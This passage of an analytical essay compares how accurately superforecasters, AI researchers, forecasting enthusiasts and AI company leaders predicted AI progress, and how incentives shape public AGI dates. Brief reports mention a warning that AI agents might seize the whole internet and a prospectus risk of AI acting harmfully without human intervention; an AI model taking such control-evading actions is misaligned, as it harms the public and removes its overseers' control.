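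Other milestones are closer to their predicted dates or harder to grade. The survey's median forecast for speech that listeners can't tell from a human recording was 2026. In a 2025 study in PLOS One, Lavan and colleagues found that people judged AI copies of particular voices to be human almost as often as real recordings. The median forecast for a song good enough for the US Top 40 was also 2026. An AI-generated song topped Billboard's country downloads chart in November 2025, but that chart is much smaller. The Go milestone requires an AI to beat the best players after training on no more games than they have played, so a system that needs more games to beat them doesn't meet it.

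The founders of AI were decades too early in predicting when computers would master mathematics, while researchers in 2016 expected AI to succeed at the Putnam competition decades later than it did. Anyone using the 2016 dates to predict which kinds of research AI could soon help with would have ranked mathematics last.

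## AI company leaders against other forecasters since 2022

Forecasters kept underestimating AI's progress in mathematics after the 2016 survey. Gizmodo reports that in 2022 experts expected an AI to win a gold medal in 2030 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

The experts gave that date in a tournament, where everyone answered the same questions. Company leaders mostly make their forecasts in interviews, essays and posts, so comparing them with superforecasters, AI experts or the public takes more guesswork than comparing those three groups with one another.

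### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part, some of them superforecasters and others domain experts in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

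Four of the resolved questions were about AI milestones. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Milestone | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
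| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The outcomes surprised both groups, the superforecasters more than the experts. On a typical question, the experts gave the outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four probabilities in each column gives about 0.2% for the experts and 0.003% for the superforecasters, but this ratio of about 65 overstates the experts' advantage because it treats the outcomes as independent. All four depended on whether language models would improve quickly, and if they count as one event, the experts' advantage is only two- to fourfold.

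The experts may have done better on AI because they were more optimistic rather than better informed. In climate technology, where progress was slow, expert optimism made the forecasts worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The climate experts and AI experts were different people, but both groups expected more progress in their own field than superforecasters did.

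Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. As in Tetlock's studies, some knowledge improved accuracy a lot, but further expertise added little.

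Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. These rules were hard to beat because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, but it didn't beat extending the trend.

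The tournament provides little evidence about people who build AI in particular, because a domain expert in AI may study its risks or regulation and never have designed a model.

### LEAP's forecasts and what happened

LEAP, the panel whose AGI dates appeared earlier, includes more people who build AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists and technical staff at frontier companies. The first survey was in summer 2025, so some of the short-range forecasts can already be checked.

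Several of these forecasts use benchmarks. FrontierMath, built by the research organisation Epoch AI, has hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. LiveCodeBench Pro tests models on difficult programming problems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate. The outcomes below come mainly from LEAP's later reports and Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

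| Question | Median expert's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 | 31% | About 41% |
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2027 | 55% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems in 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by the end of 2030 | 33% | Reached about five years early |
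| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 | 20% chance | Solution published in September 2026 |

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow. The median expert had given a 60% chance of this by 2040.

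The median expert gave a 25% chance that the best FrontierMath score would pass 70% by the end of 2027, and a 25% chance that it would pass 93% by the end of 2030. A score of 94% in September 2026 beat both. Well-calibrated forecasters should see results that high a quarter of the time, so one such result would be unremarkable, but every row of the table points to progress that was faster than expected or on course to be.

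The programming result is weaker evidence than it looks. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the panel answered between 20 November and 20 December 2025 and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon afterwards. One reader pointed out that the relevant set had only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, but none had solved more than one. The best score by a single model therefore rose from one problem to five, while the total number solved by any model rose much less. Todd gives a higher score of 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight of the 15.

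Extending the trend would also have underestimated progress on FrontierMath. The best score rose from 19% in April 2025 to 41% at the end of the year. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, so a sensible way to extend the trend is to multiply the odds of solving a problem by the same factor in each equal period. The odds roughly tripled in those eight and a half months, from 0.23 to 0.69. Tripling them again would give a score of about 67% in September 2026, far above what the experts expected for the end of 2027 but well below the actual 94%.

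Technical background made little difference to what people predicted. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists, two groups at a time, on many forecasts. Only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. If working in the industry gave people a much clearer view of the next few years, industry professionals should have predicted something different from the economists. However, the groups were small enough that the survey could have missed modest differences, and "industry" includes many people who have never seen an unreleased model.

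Superforecasters also mostly agreed with the experts. Murphy and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in 69% of the forecasts about AI progress, and in most of the others superforecasters expected less progress. LEAP asked superforecasters, experts and the public to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, first in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the average rating rose most among superforecasters, by 0.39, compared with 0.20 among experts and 0.07 among the public. The median superforecaster was slightly more bullish than the median expert about METR's time horizon by spring 2026.

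### What AI researchers said in surveys

Surveys of AI researchers reach many more people than LEAP does, but each person usually gives the questions less thought. AI Impacts followed its 2016 survey with others in 2022 (738 respondents), 2023 (2,778) and 2024 (1,580) (AI Impacts, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* and accompanying list of surveys).

The largest of these surveys shows how quickly researchers' forecasts can change. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the equivalent date in the previous year's survey. Researchers had just seen ChatGPT and GPT-4, so a large change was reasonable. Sarma and colleagues leave open whether it reflects real evidence or the old habit of placing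 AGI 15 to 25 years away. The 2047 date was 24 years away at the time, so it also fits that habit.

The December 2024 survey, which AI Impacts published in 2026, contains a more serious mistake. Todd reports that the median researcher expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. AI did so in less than two years. Everyone surveyed had published at a leading AI conference, so they were competent builders by most standards, but in this case that skill didn't give them even a roughly correct date.

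In 2023, Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI's future, concluded that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts. It urged them to write down forecasts for 2024 and 2025 so that they couldn't later persuade themselves they had seen the results coming.

### Forecasters who expected rapid progress

People who already thought AGI was near did better on some of these questions. The AI Digest, an educational website about AI, asked its readers to forecast what would happen in 2025, and Epoch AI reviewed the 421 responses. Nearly three quarters of the respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

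| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is an expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer-security contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a desktop computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
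| Americans who name computers or technological change as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These mostly junior enthusiasts forecast the FrontierMath result almost exactly, about a year ahead. LEAP's experts, who were much more eminent, forecast 31% on the same question only about half a year ahead. The enthusiasts may have been lucky that progress that year matched their optimism. Their forecast for SWE-Bench Verified was too high, and even their forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low.

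They did less well on yes-or-no questions about risk. OpenAI rates how dangerous its models could be in several areas, and the survey asked whether the ratings would rise. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and 65% for models acting autonomously. All three ratings rose. The Brier score for these medians is (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.12) / 3, or about 0.26, almost the same as the 0.25 for answering 50% each time.

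Cotra, who came third among the survey's 421 participants and now works at METR, soon thought a forecast made in January 2026 looked much too conservative. Cotra had expected the length of software task that AI completes half the time to rise from about five hours to 24 hours by the end of 2026 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By early March, METR had measured about 12 hours for a newer model, though this measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

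Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher, collected forecasts about AI and found that people on all sides were overconfident. Someone can be right that progress will be fast and still give too narrow a range for how fast. Having been surprised by fast progress therefore doesn't justify predicting faster progress with great confidence.

### How AI 2027 has held up

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, made an unusually large number of specific predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) grade their own scenario by estimating how fast each measure progressed relative to the scenario. A 100% score means progress matched the scenario's pace, and 50% means it was half as fast.

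In February 2026, they estimated that overall progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised the estimate to about 75%. At 65%, an event the scenario placed a year ahead would take about 18 months, and at 75% it would take 16. Todd cites a somewhat higher range of 70% to 90%. Few of the forecasts in this section came closer, though the scenario seemed extreme to many people when it came out.

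The errors went in both directions. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%, but the best real score was 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months after the scenario predicted companies would reach it. But its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario also predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's real figure at around $65 billion.

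The overall grade also depends on how the graders combine the measures. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category, which gave between 58% and 66% in February. Counting each prediction separately would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. For METR's time horizon, they had to choose which of their own curves to grade. Real progress was at 104% of the pace in one version of their model but 66% of the pace on their published graph, which contained an error. They explain these choices openly, but they were grading their own work.

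### Todd's comparison with company leaders

Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and belongs to the LEAP panel, looked back over 18 months in October 2026 and ranked the groups. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who expected what leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have done "pretty well".

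This is the most favourable evidence so far for listening to the people who run AI companies, but the comparison is informal. Superforecasters, experts and the public answered fixed questions with numbers, whereas the leaders' forecasts come from their many public remarks, which somebody has to select and interpret. Murphy and colleagues, who collected some of these remarks, warn that they can't directly compare the remarks with LEAP's questions.

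The ranking doesn't hold on every question either. Superforecasters and experts gave similar forecasts for FrontierMath, and the public was further off, expecting a score of only 50% by 2030. Todd also expects faster AI progress than most of the panel does, although he is candid about how his own forecasts have turned out. He had expected a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem by December 2027.

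A range of six to 18 months is also generous, because it covers both a six-month prediction that comes true on time and one that takes three times as long. Any such rule also risks leaving out promises that haven't come true, because nobody yet knows how late they will be. If a leader makes ten predictions for six months ahead and five come true within 18 months, the average delay among those five leaves out the other five.

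The AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades prominent AI predictions, makes leaders look much worse than Todd does. By September 2026 it had settled five forecasts and counted one hit, a prediction that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. The four misses were Hinton's forecast about radiologists and one each from Amodei, Altman and Musk. Part of the difference is that the site grades each forecast at its deadline, so it counts a six-month forecast as a miss if the event takes nine months, whereas Todd would call the forecast slightly early. The site also picks what it calls the loudest predictions, which are probably bolder than average. With only five forecasts, its 20% hit rate is no better an estimate than Todd's impression.

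### Four individual forecasts

Judgments of a forecast can depend heavily on its wording. In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in 12 months. The first deadline passed in September 2025 without agreement on whose code he had meant. One LEAP panellist called the forecast "a fantastic dud", but took it to cover all coding in the United States, a broader claim than one about Anthropic.

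In October 2025 Amodei said that the 90% figure was now true within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. The forecast was clearly wrong if he had meant code in general. If he had meant only those companies, it came true about a month late by his own account, but it was also a much less impressive forecast, because Amodei can influence how Anthropic's engineers write code.

Altman was more cautious. In January 2025 he wrote that during the year "we may see the first AI agents" join the workforce and "materially change the output of companies". Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The AI Forecast Ledger marks Altman's forecast as a miss, which seems right for general-purpose agents. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that OpenAI released one in July 2025 that could book a trip, but such agents did not gain many users.

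Coding agents did much better. By September 2025 Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in revenue at an annual rate of more than $500 million, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. Arguably, the first agents had joined the workforce, at least in software, but it is harder to show that they had changed companies' output by the end of the year. Because Altman wrote "may", even a year without any useful agents wouldn't strictly have proved him wrong. If the forecast counts as a miss, reading "may" as 30% gives a Brier penalty of 0.09, and reading it as 80% gives 0.64.

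Musk was the furthest off. In December 2024 he wrote that it was "increasingly likely" that AI would be smarter than any one person by the end of 2025, and perhaps smarter than all of humanity by 2027 or 2028. At the end of 2025, the best AI still failed about 59% of FrontierMath's problems. Mathematicians had written all of them and knew how to solve them, so at least some people were still better than AI at some kinds of thinking. "Increasingly likely" is also hard to prove wrong, since a probability can rise from 1% to 5% and still be low. But Musk also put the chance that AI would exceed all humans combined by 2030 at about 100%, and that forecast can be proved wrong.

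In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a computer scientist and former chief executive of Google, correctly predicted that AI would soon make major advances in mathematics. Todd names him as one of the few people who did. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", but 14 months later OpenAI published its AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize Problem. Todd gives no probability for the forecast, so it can't have a Brier score. Todd also chose it after the result was known, from the many predictions that prominent people made about AI that summer.

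These four forecasts suggest that Todd's six-to-18-month rule works for only some leaders. It fits the narrow reading of Amodei's forecast and perhaps Altman's forecast. Musk predicted an AI smarter than every human in about a year, and two years later people still dispute whether one exists. Treating "company leaders" as one group hides the difference between people whose promises come slightly late and people who promise something for next year every year, as Musk did with self-driving cars.

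### Capability, adoption and jobs

Leaders' forecasts look more accurate on AI's capabilities than on its economic effects. Todd agrees with most forecasters that AI hasn't yet had a large effect on GDP or employment. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, a period that ends in 2030. In August 2025 Musk told a user who expected AI and robots to replace all jobs by 2030 that the estimate was "about right".

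LEAP's experts expected a much milder effect. Their median forecast was that the number of white-collar jobs in the United States would grow by 2% between the start of 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the earlier trend continued. A quarter expected a fall of more than 4%, though even a fall of that size would be far from replacing everyone. These forecasts haven't resolved either, and the experts' record on benchmarks is a reason not to rely on them too heavily.

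Revenue has been an exception to the slow adoption of AI. The 421 AI Digest readers underestimated the revenue of three leading companies by almost half, although most of them expected AGI early. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic together would reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and Todd puts the actual figure at $100 billion by July. The share of work done with AI's help also grew faster than expected, reaching 5.7% by the end of 2025, whereas most of the LEAP panel had forecast about 4%. The effects on jobs are still hard to see, however.

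Benchmarks may also exaggerate what AI can do in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark estimates of AI time horizons, the length of tasks AI can complete, with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The task lengths in *AI 2027* were more than 100 times too long by the same standard.

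Naam's figures seem to conflict with the 75% grade for *AI 2027*, but they measure different things. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged many indicators, including revenue, computing power and benchmark scores. Naam looked at only one, the one that comes closest to measuring whether AI can replace a human researcher. Real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks and often depend on information that only a colleague knows. They may also be harder for AI than most office work, so Naam's ratios may not apply to other jobs.

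For someone planning alignment research, the length of tasks AI can complete inside laboratories probably matters more than a mathematics score, because it is better evidence of how soon AI could take over much of AI research. A leader can forecast next year's benchmarks correctly and still predict that change much too early.

### From next year's benchmarks to AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute used its 2022 tournament to test whether people who predicted 2025 accurately held different views about the long run. Participants had forecast the risk of various catastrophes by 2100, including ones that AI might cause. The correlations between their short-range accuracy and these forecasts were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

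Nobody knows which long-range forecasts are right, so short-range accuracy may still help in judging them. But a planner can't settle the argument by asking the best short-range forecasters, because they disagree with one another as much as everyone else does.

Epoch AI similarly found that respondents to the AI Digest survey who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those with later dates did slightly better, though the difference could easily be due to chance. One reason is that people can agree about benchmarks and disagree about what they mean. Someone may expect AI to score 95% on every test by 2027 and still think AGI is twenty years away, because the tests leave out most of what workers do.

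The record since 2022 is also weaker evidence than the number of questions suggests. Todd explains that in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether a recent acceleration in AI progress would last. It did, and that decided many of the benchmark questions together. If fast and slow periods are equally likely, someone with no special insight who always predicts fast progress has a 50% chance of looking like the best forecaster over any one period, no matter how many questions there are.

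Company leaders may have done well for the same reason. They had been optimistic for years, and then progress happened to accelerate. Alternatively, they may have known the acceleration would last because they had seen results that outsiders hadn't. This is plausible for forecasts a few months ahead, since laboratories test models before releasing them. But industry professionals on the LEAP panel, some of whom work at those laboratories, gave much the same forecasts as economists.

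A slowdown would help separate the two explanations. Leaders with good private information would see it coming and move their dates back before the public benchmarks levelled off, while leaders who are merely optimistic would keep making the same forecasts. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The domain experts put the chance at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%.

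## How incentives and selection shape the dates the public hears

Todd found that company leaders have lately been only slightly too optimistic, but that doesn't explain why they give the dates they do. Leaders may name an early date because they believe it or because it is good for business. Even if every builder were honest, the dates that reach the public could be too early, because people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to become builders, and early dates may be more likely to make the news.

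| What may distort the date | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The builder exaggerates | Private messages or spending that don't fit the public date |
| People who expect AGI soon are likelier to become builders | Dates people gave before joining a laboratory, compared with those of people who never joined |
| Journalists pick the boldest dates | Everything else the builder said about AGI at the time |
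| Journalists ask only the builders whose earlier bets paid off | A list of everyone who made similar bets, including those who failed |
| Builders rely on the same data and on each other | Dates that all move together after one event |

### What builders gain and lose

Early dates can attract money, recruits and political attention. Musk helped to found OpenAI in 2015 and later sued it, accusing Altman and Brockman of secretly turning it towards making money. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows how carefully the founders thought about their audience. In November 2015 Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, "to avoid sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook. He said the money was real and that he would cover whatever others didn't. KTVU's *Live updates* puts his contribution in the first years at $38 million. In December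 he told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent".

The release gave no date for AGI and said it was hard to predict when human-level AI would arrive. OpenAI could evidently recruit excellent researchers without promising them AGI soon.

Investors heard bolder claims. In August 2017 Altman asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, for the computing power to train a system to beat the best players of the video game Dota 2. GeekWire reports that the project needed 10,000 servers and that Altman thought it would be "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI". Microsoft's cloud executives balked at the cost. According to TechCentral.ie, Nadella wrote that he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing, and that Musk was telling everyone it was on the verge of big AGI breakthroughs.

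Microsoft turned OpenAI down at first, then invested $1 billion in 2019 and $13 billion in total. By the trial in 2026, its stake was worth $228 billion. AGI did not arrive soon after Musk's remarks, but anyone who invested because of them would still have done extremely well. Investors therefore have less reason than alignment planners to punish a forecaster whose date turns out to be too early.

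Early dates can also bring embarrassment and calls for regulation. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters, including a former Anthropic researcher who had resigned over safety, demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI by itself. Some builders also give early dates because they are worried. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei warned in September that AI might be only six to 12 months away from being able to direct a swarm of agents to seize the whole internet. That warning, a month before Anthropic filed to sell shares, was unlikely to reassure investors, though it does imply that the technology is extraordinarily powerful.

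Late dates can be just as convenient, since a company that wants to avoid regulation has reason to call AGI distant. After giving the date in the earlier table, LeCun left Meta and started a company to develop an alternative to language models. His doubts about language models now suit his business, although he held them long before he started it.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want similar things. But if a chief executive would publicly predict AGI within three years whatever they privately expected, a planner learns nothing from the prediction.

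In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out what happens when the interests of an informed speaker and a listener partly agree. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 20 years. A builder knows when it will arrive and wants the public to expect it two years too early. The public knows about this bias. If people took exact dates at face value, the builder would subtract two years. If people then added two years back, the builder would subtract more, so the public couldn't trust exact dates.

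This builder can still credibly give the public a vaguer message, but nothing more precise than whether AGI is less or more than 14 years away. People who hear "less" will expect it in about seven years, the middle of that range, and people who hear "more" will expect it in about 17. If the true answer is exactly 14, the builder wants people to expect 12, which is equally far from seven and 17, so the builder gains nothing by lying. The builder prefers to say "less" for any earlier date and "more" for any later one. If the builder's bias were five years or larger, even this message would not be credible, and the public would learn nothing.

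Real builders don't know when AGI will arrive, and the public can only guess at their biases. But the model still gives planners a reason to treat "AGI in three years" from someone with a stake in the forecast as a rough claim that AGI is fairly near.

### What makes a statement costly

A statement is more credible if the speaker stands to lose something if it is false. A bet meets this condition, but how much confidence it shows depends on the odds. Kurzweil's even-money bet with Kapor shows that he thought a computer would more likely than not pass the Turing test by 2029. To show 90% confidence, he would have had to risk $9 for every $1 he stood to win. The stake also has to matter to the person. In 2022 Gary Marcus offered to bet Musk $100,000 that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2029. Musk didn't take the bet, but that reveals very little about what he believed, because $100,000 matters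 little to someone so rich.

Forecasters who publish their own errors also open themselves to criticism. Lifland and Kokotajlo gave critics material to use against them when they graded *AI 2027*, and so did Cotra when she admitted that she had underestimated AI. Someone who only wanted attention would have little reason to write such reviews, though writing them doesn't make the next forecast right. Company leaders have published nothing as systematic about their own dates.

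Spending commitments are much larger, and Amodei has explained how Anthropic's relate to his timeline. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, he gave about even odds that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive within one to three years, and a 95% or 99% chance that it would arrive within ten. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why Anthropic wasn't buying as much computing power as it could, given those odds.

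Amodei said that a company has to reserve data centres one to two years ahead. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. But Anthropic would go bankrupt if it bought computing power on that scale and revenue came to only $800 billion. Amodei preferred to risk having too little computing power to meet demand, as Fortune (2026) also reported.

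Patel objected that this caution would suit someone who thought such an economy was ten years away. Amodei said that wasn't his view. He was fairly confident about the technology but less sure how long it would take to bring in trillions of dollars. That might take one or two years or, at a stretch, five.

His reply is consistent with his odds. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within three years thinks it is just as likely to take longer, and shouldn't sign contracts that would ruin the company if it does. He may even have been too cautious. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, compared with the roughly $11 billion that tenfold growth from the start of the year would have brought in that quarter.

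Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about 12 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. A company wouldn't promise that much if its leaders expected AI to stall. But it might do so because it expects to sell a lot of coding software, even if it doesn't expect AGI. Much of the money at risk also belongs to investors, so the spending is weaker evidence of a chief executive's beliefs than an equal bet of the executive's own money would be.

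### A contract that depended on AGI

Under a former clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights once OpenAI achieved AGI. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft one to deny it. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) follows the wording from 2019, when OpenAI offered to license its "pre-AGI technologies".

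The definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter was too vague to settle a dispute over whether AGI had been achieved. Under a 2023 agreement, it would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. That test is easier to check, but a company could pass it with very profitable narrow tools. From October 2025, a panel of independent experts had to verify any declaration of AGI.

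The clause ended in April 2026. Under the terms OpenAI published then, its payments to Microsoft run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Three months later, Altman called AGI very close. The deal doesn't show whether he expected a panel to verify AGI soon. Giving up the clause may reflect doubt, because the clause would have been valuable if verification were near. But OpenAI got a cap on its payments and the freedom to sell through any cloud provider in return, and it may have valued those more than a clause that could lead to years of argument.

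By September 2026, declaring AGI had fewer consequences for OpenAI. When Brockman said that month that he believed the company had reached AGI, no contract depended on his statement. Six months earlier, a formal declaration would have gone to experts for review.

Companies also have to be careful in a share prospectus, because investors can sue if it misleads them. Ortutay reports that Anthropic devoted 93 of 335 pages to risks, while SpaceX used 38 of more than 250. Anthropic's risks include AI systems that take harmful actions "independently and at scale without human intervention". Lawyers have good reason to list even a risk that nobody in the company takes seriously, since leaving one out can get the company sued. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the danger so that Anthropic sounds like a normal company. If so, its leaders sound more alarmed in public than they do to investors,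 which is the opposite of what one would expect if the warnings were a sales pitch to investors.

### What builders said in private

In private, Musk also expected AGI early. In February 2016 he wrote to OpenAI's other leaders that DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% in two to three years, though it might not pass 50%. He was surprised that AI researchers were taking so long to work out how machines could form concepts, which didn't sound "super hard" to him.

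Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, replied the same morning that solving concepts would not be enough. He said AI also needed to learn without labelled examples, apply what it had learned to new tasks and keep learning throughout its life. He added that it was still bad at language and that the field lacked key ideas. In this exchange the AI researcher was more cautious than the entrepreneur, though Sutskever expected OpenAI to have a significant result within nine months, while Musk had only set that as a goal.

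Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, described Musk in similar terms at the trial. He recalled a staff meeting in February 2018 at which Musk seemed determined to pursue AGI aggressively because another company might get there first and misuse it (The American Bazaar, 2026). Achiam objected to the rushed timeline.

These accounts suggest that Musk's early dates are sincere, but people also write private messages to persuade. In the same 2016 email, Musk urged his colleagues to recruit harder and wrote that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", so his figure for DeepMind may be deliberately high. Achiam worked for the company that Musk was suing. Both sides also chose what to publish. OpenAI released a selection of Musk's emails and later accused him of cherry-picking from Brockman's private journal. The judge dismissed Musk's claims, but the case was about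 how OpenAI had changed, so the verdict doesn't help in judging his timeline.

### What Anthropic's staff expect

If leaders were inventing early dates for investors, their employees would probably know. For *The AI expectations gap* (2026), Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked Anthropic's staff and American adults mostly the same questions. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that the survey polled 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults in August 2026.

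| | Anthropic staff | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Think AI could handle 80% or more of their present job by 2030 | More than half | 5% of workers |
| Average share of their working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 75% | 28% of workers |
| Say AI cuts a suitable task to a quarter of the time or less | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |

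The two groups mostly agreed about what AI could already do. In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues therefore attributed the disagreement to different experiences of AI rather than different theories of how it affects jobs.

The survey is good evidence that Amodei's optimism is sincere, because a company would find it hard to keep up a pretence shared by 91% of respondents. The evidence is imperfect, though, because Anthropic ran the survey itself and published it ten days before filing its prospectus. Nolan reports that the company had more than 5,000 employees in November, so only about a quarter of them may have answered. A Nobel-level discovery is also a narrower achievement than AGI.

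The survey is much weaker evidence that the staff are right. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a movement whose members had come to see AI as one of humanity's most neglected risks. They probably took powerful AI seriously before Anthropic hired them. They also hear a lot from Amodei. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes the Washington Post on his essays, long internal memos and twice-monthly talks to staff. Many of the staff write software, which AI does unusually well, so their experience may mislead them about other work. They could still be right, and a few weeks after the survey OpenAI published its solution to a Millennium Prize Problem.

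### Who becomes a builder, and whom the public hears

A laboratory can end up with mostly people who expect AGI soon, even if nobody there changes their mind. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 researchers in a field expect AGI within five years. If 30% of those 100 join a frontier laboratory, but only 2% of the other 900 do, the laboratory gets 30 researchers who expect AGI within five years and 18 who don't. More than 60% of its researchers then hold that view, compared with 10% of the field. From this kind of selection, one would expect the pattern in Armstrong's regrouped data, in which AGI researchers gave earlier dates than other AI researchers.

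News coverage adds to the effect. Gizmodo quotes Amodei as saying in early 2025 that "by 2026 or 2027" AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things. On the podcast a year later, he called his date a hunch and said he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two. The first statement makes a better headline, and builders who say they have no idea when AGI will arrive rarely make headlines.

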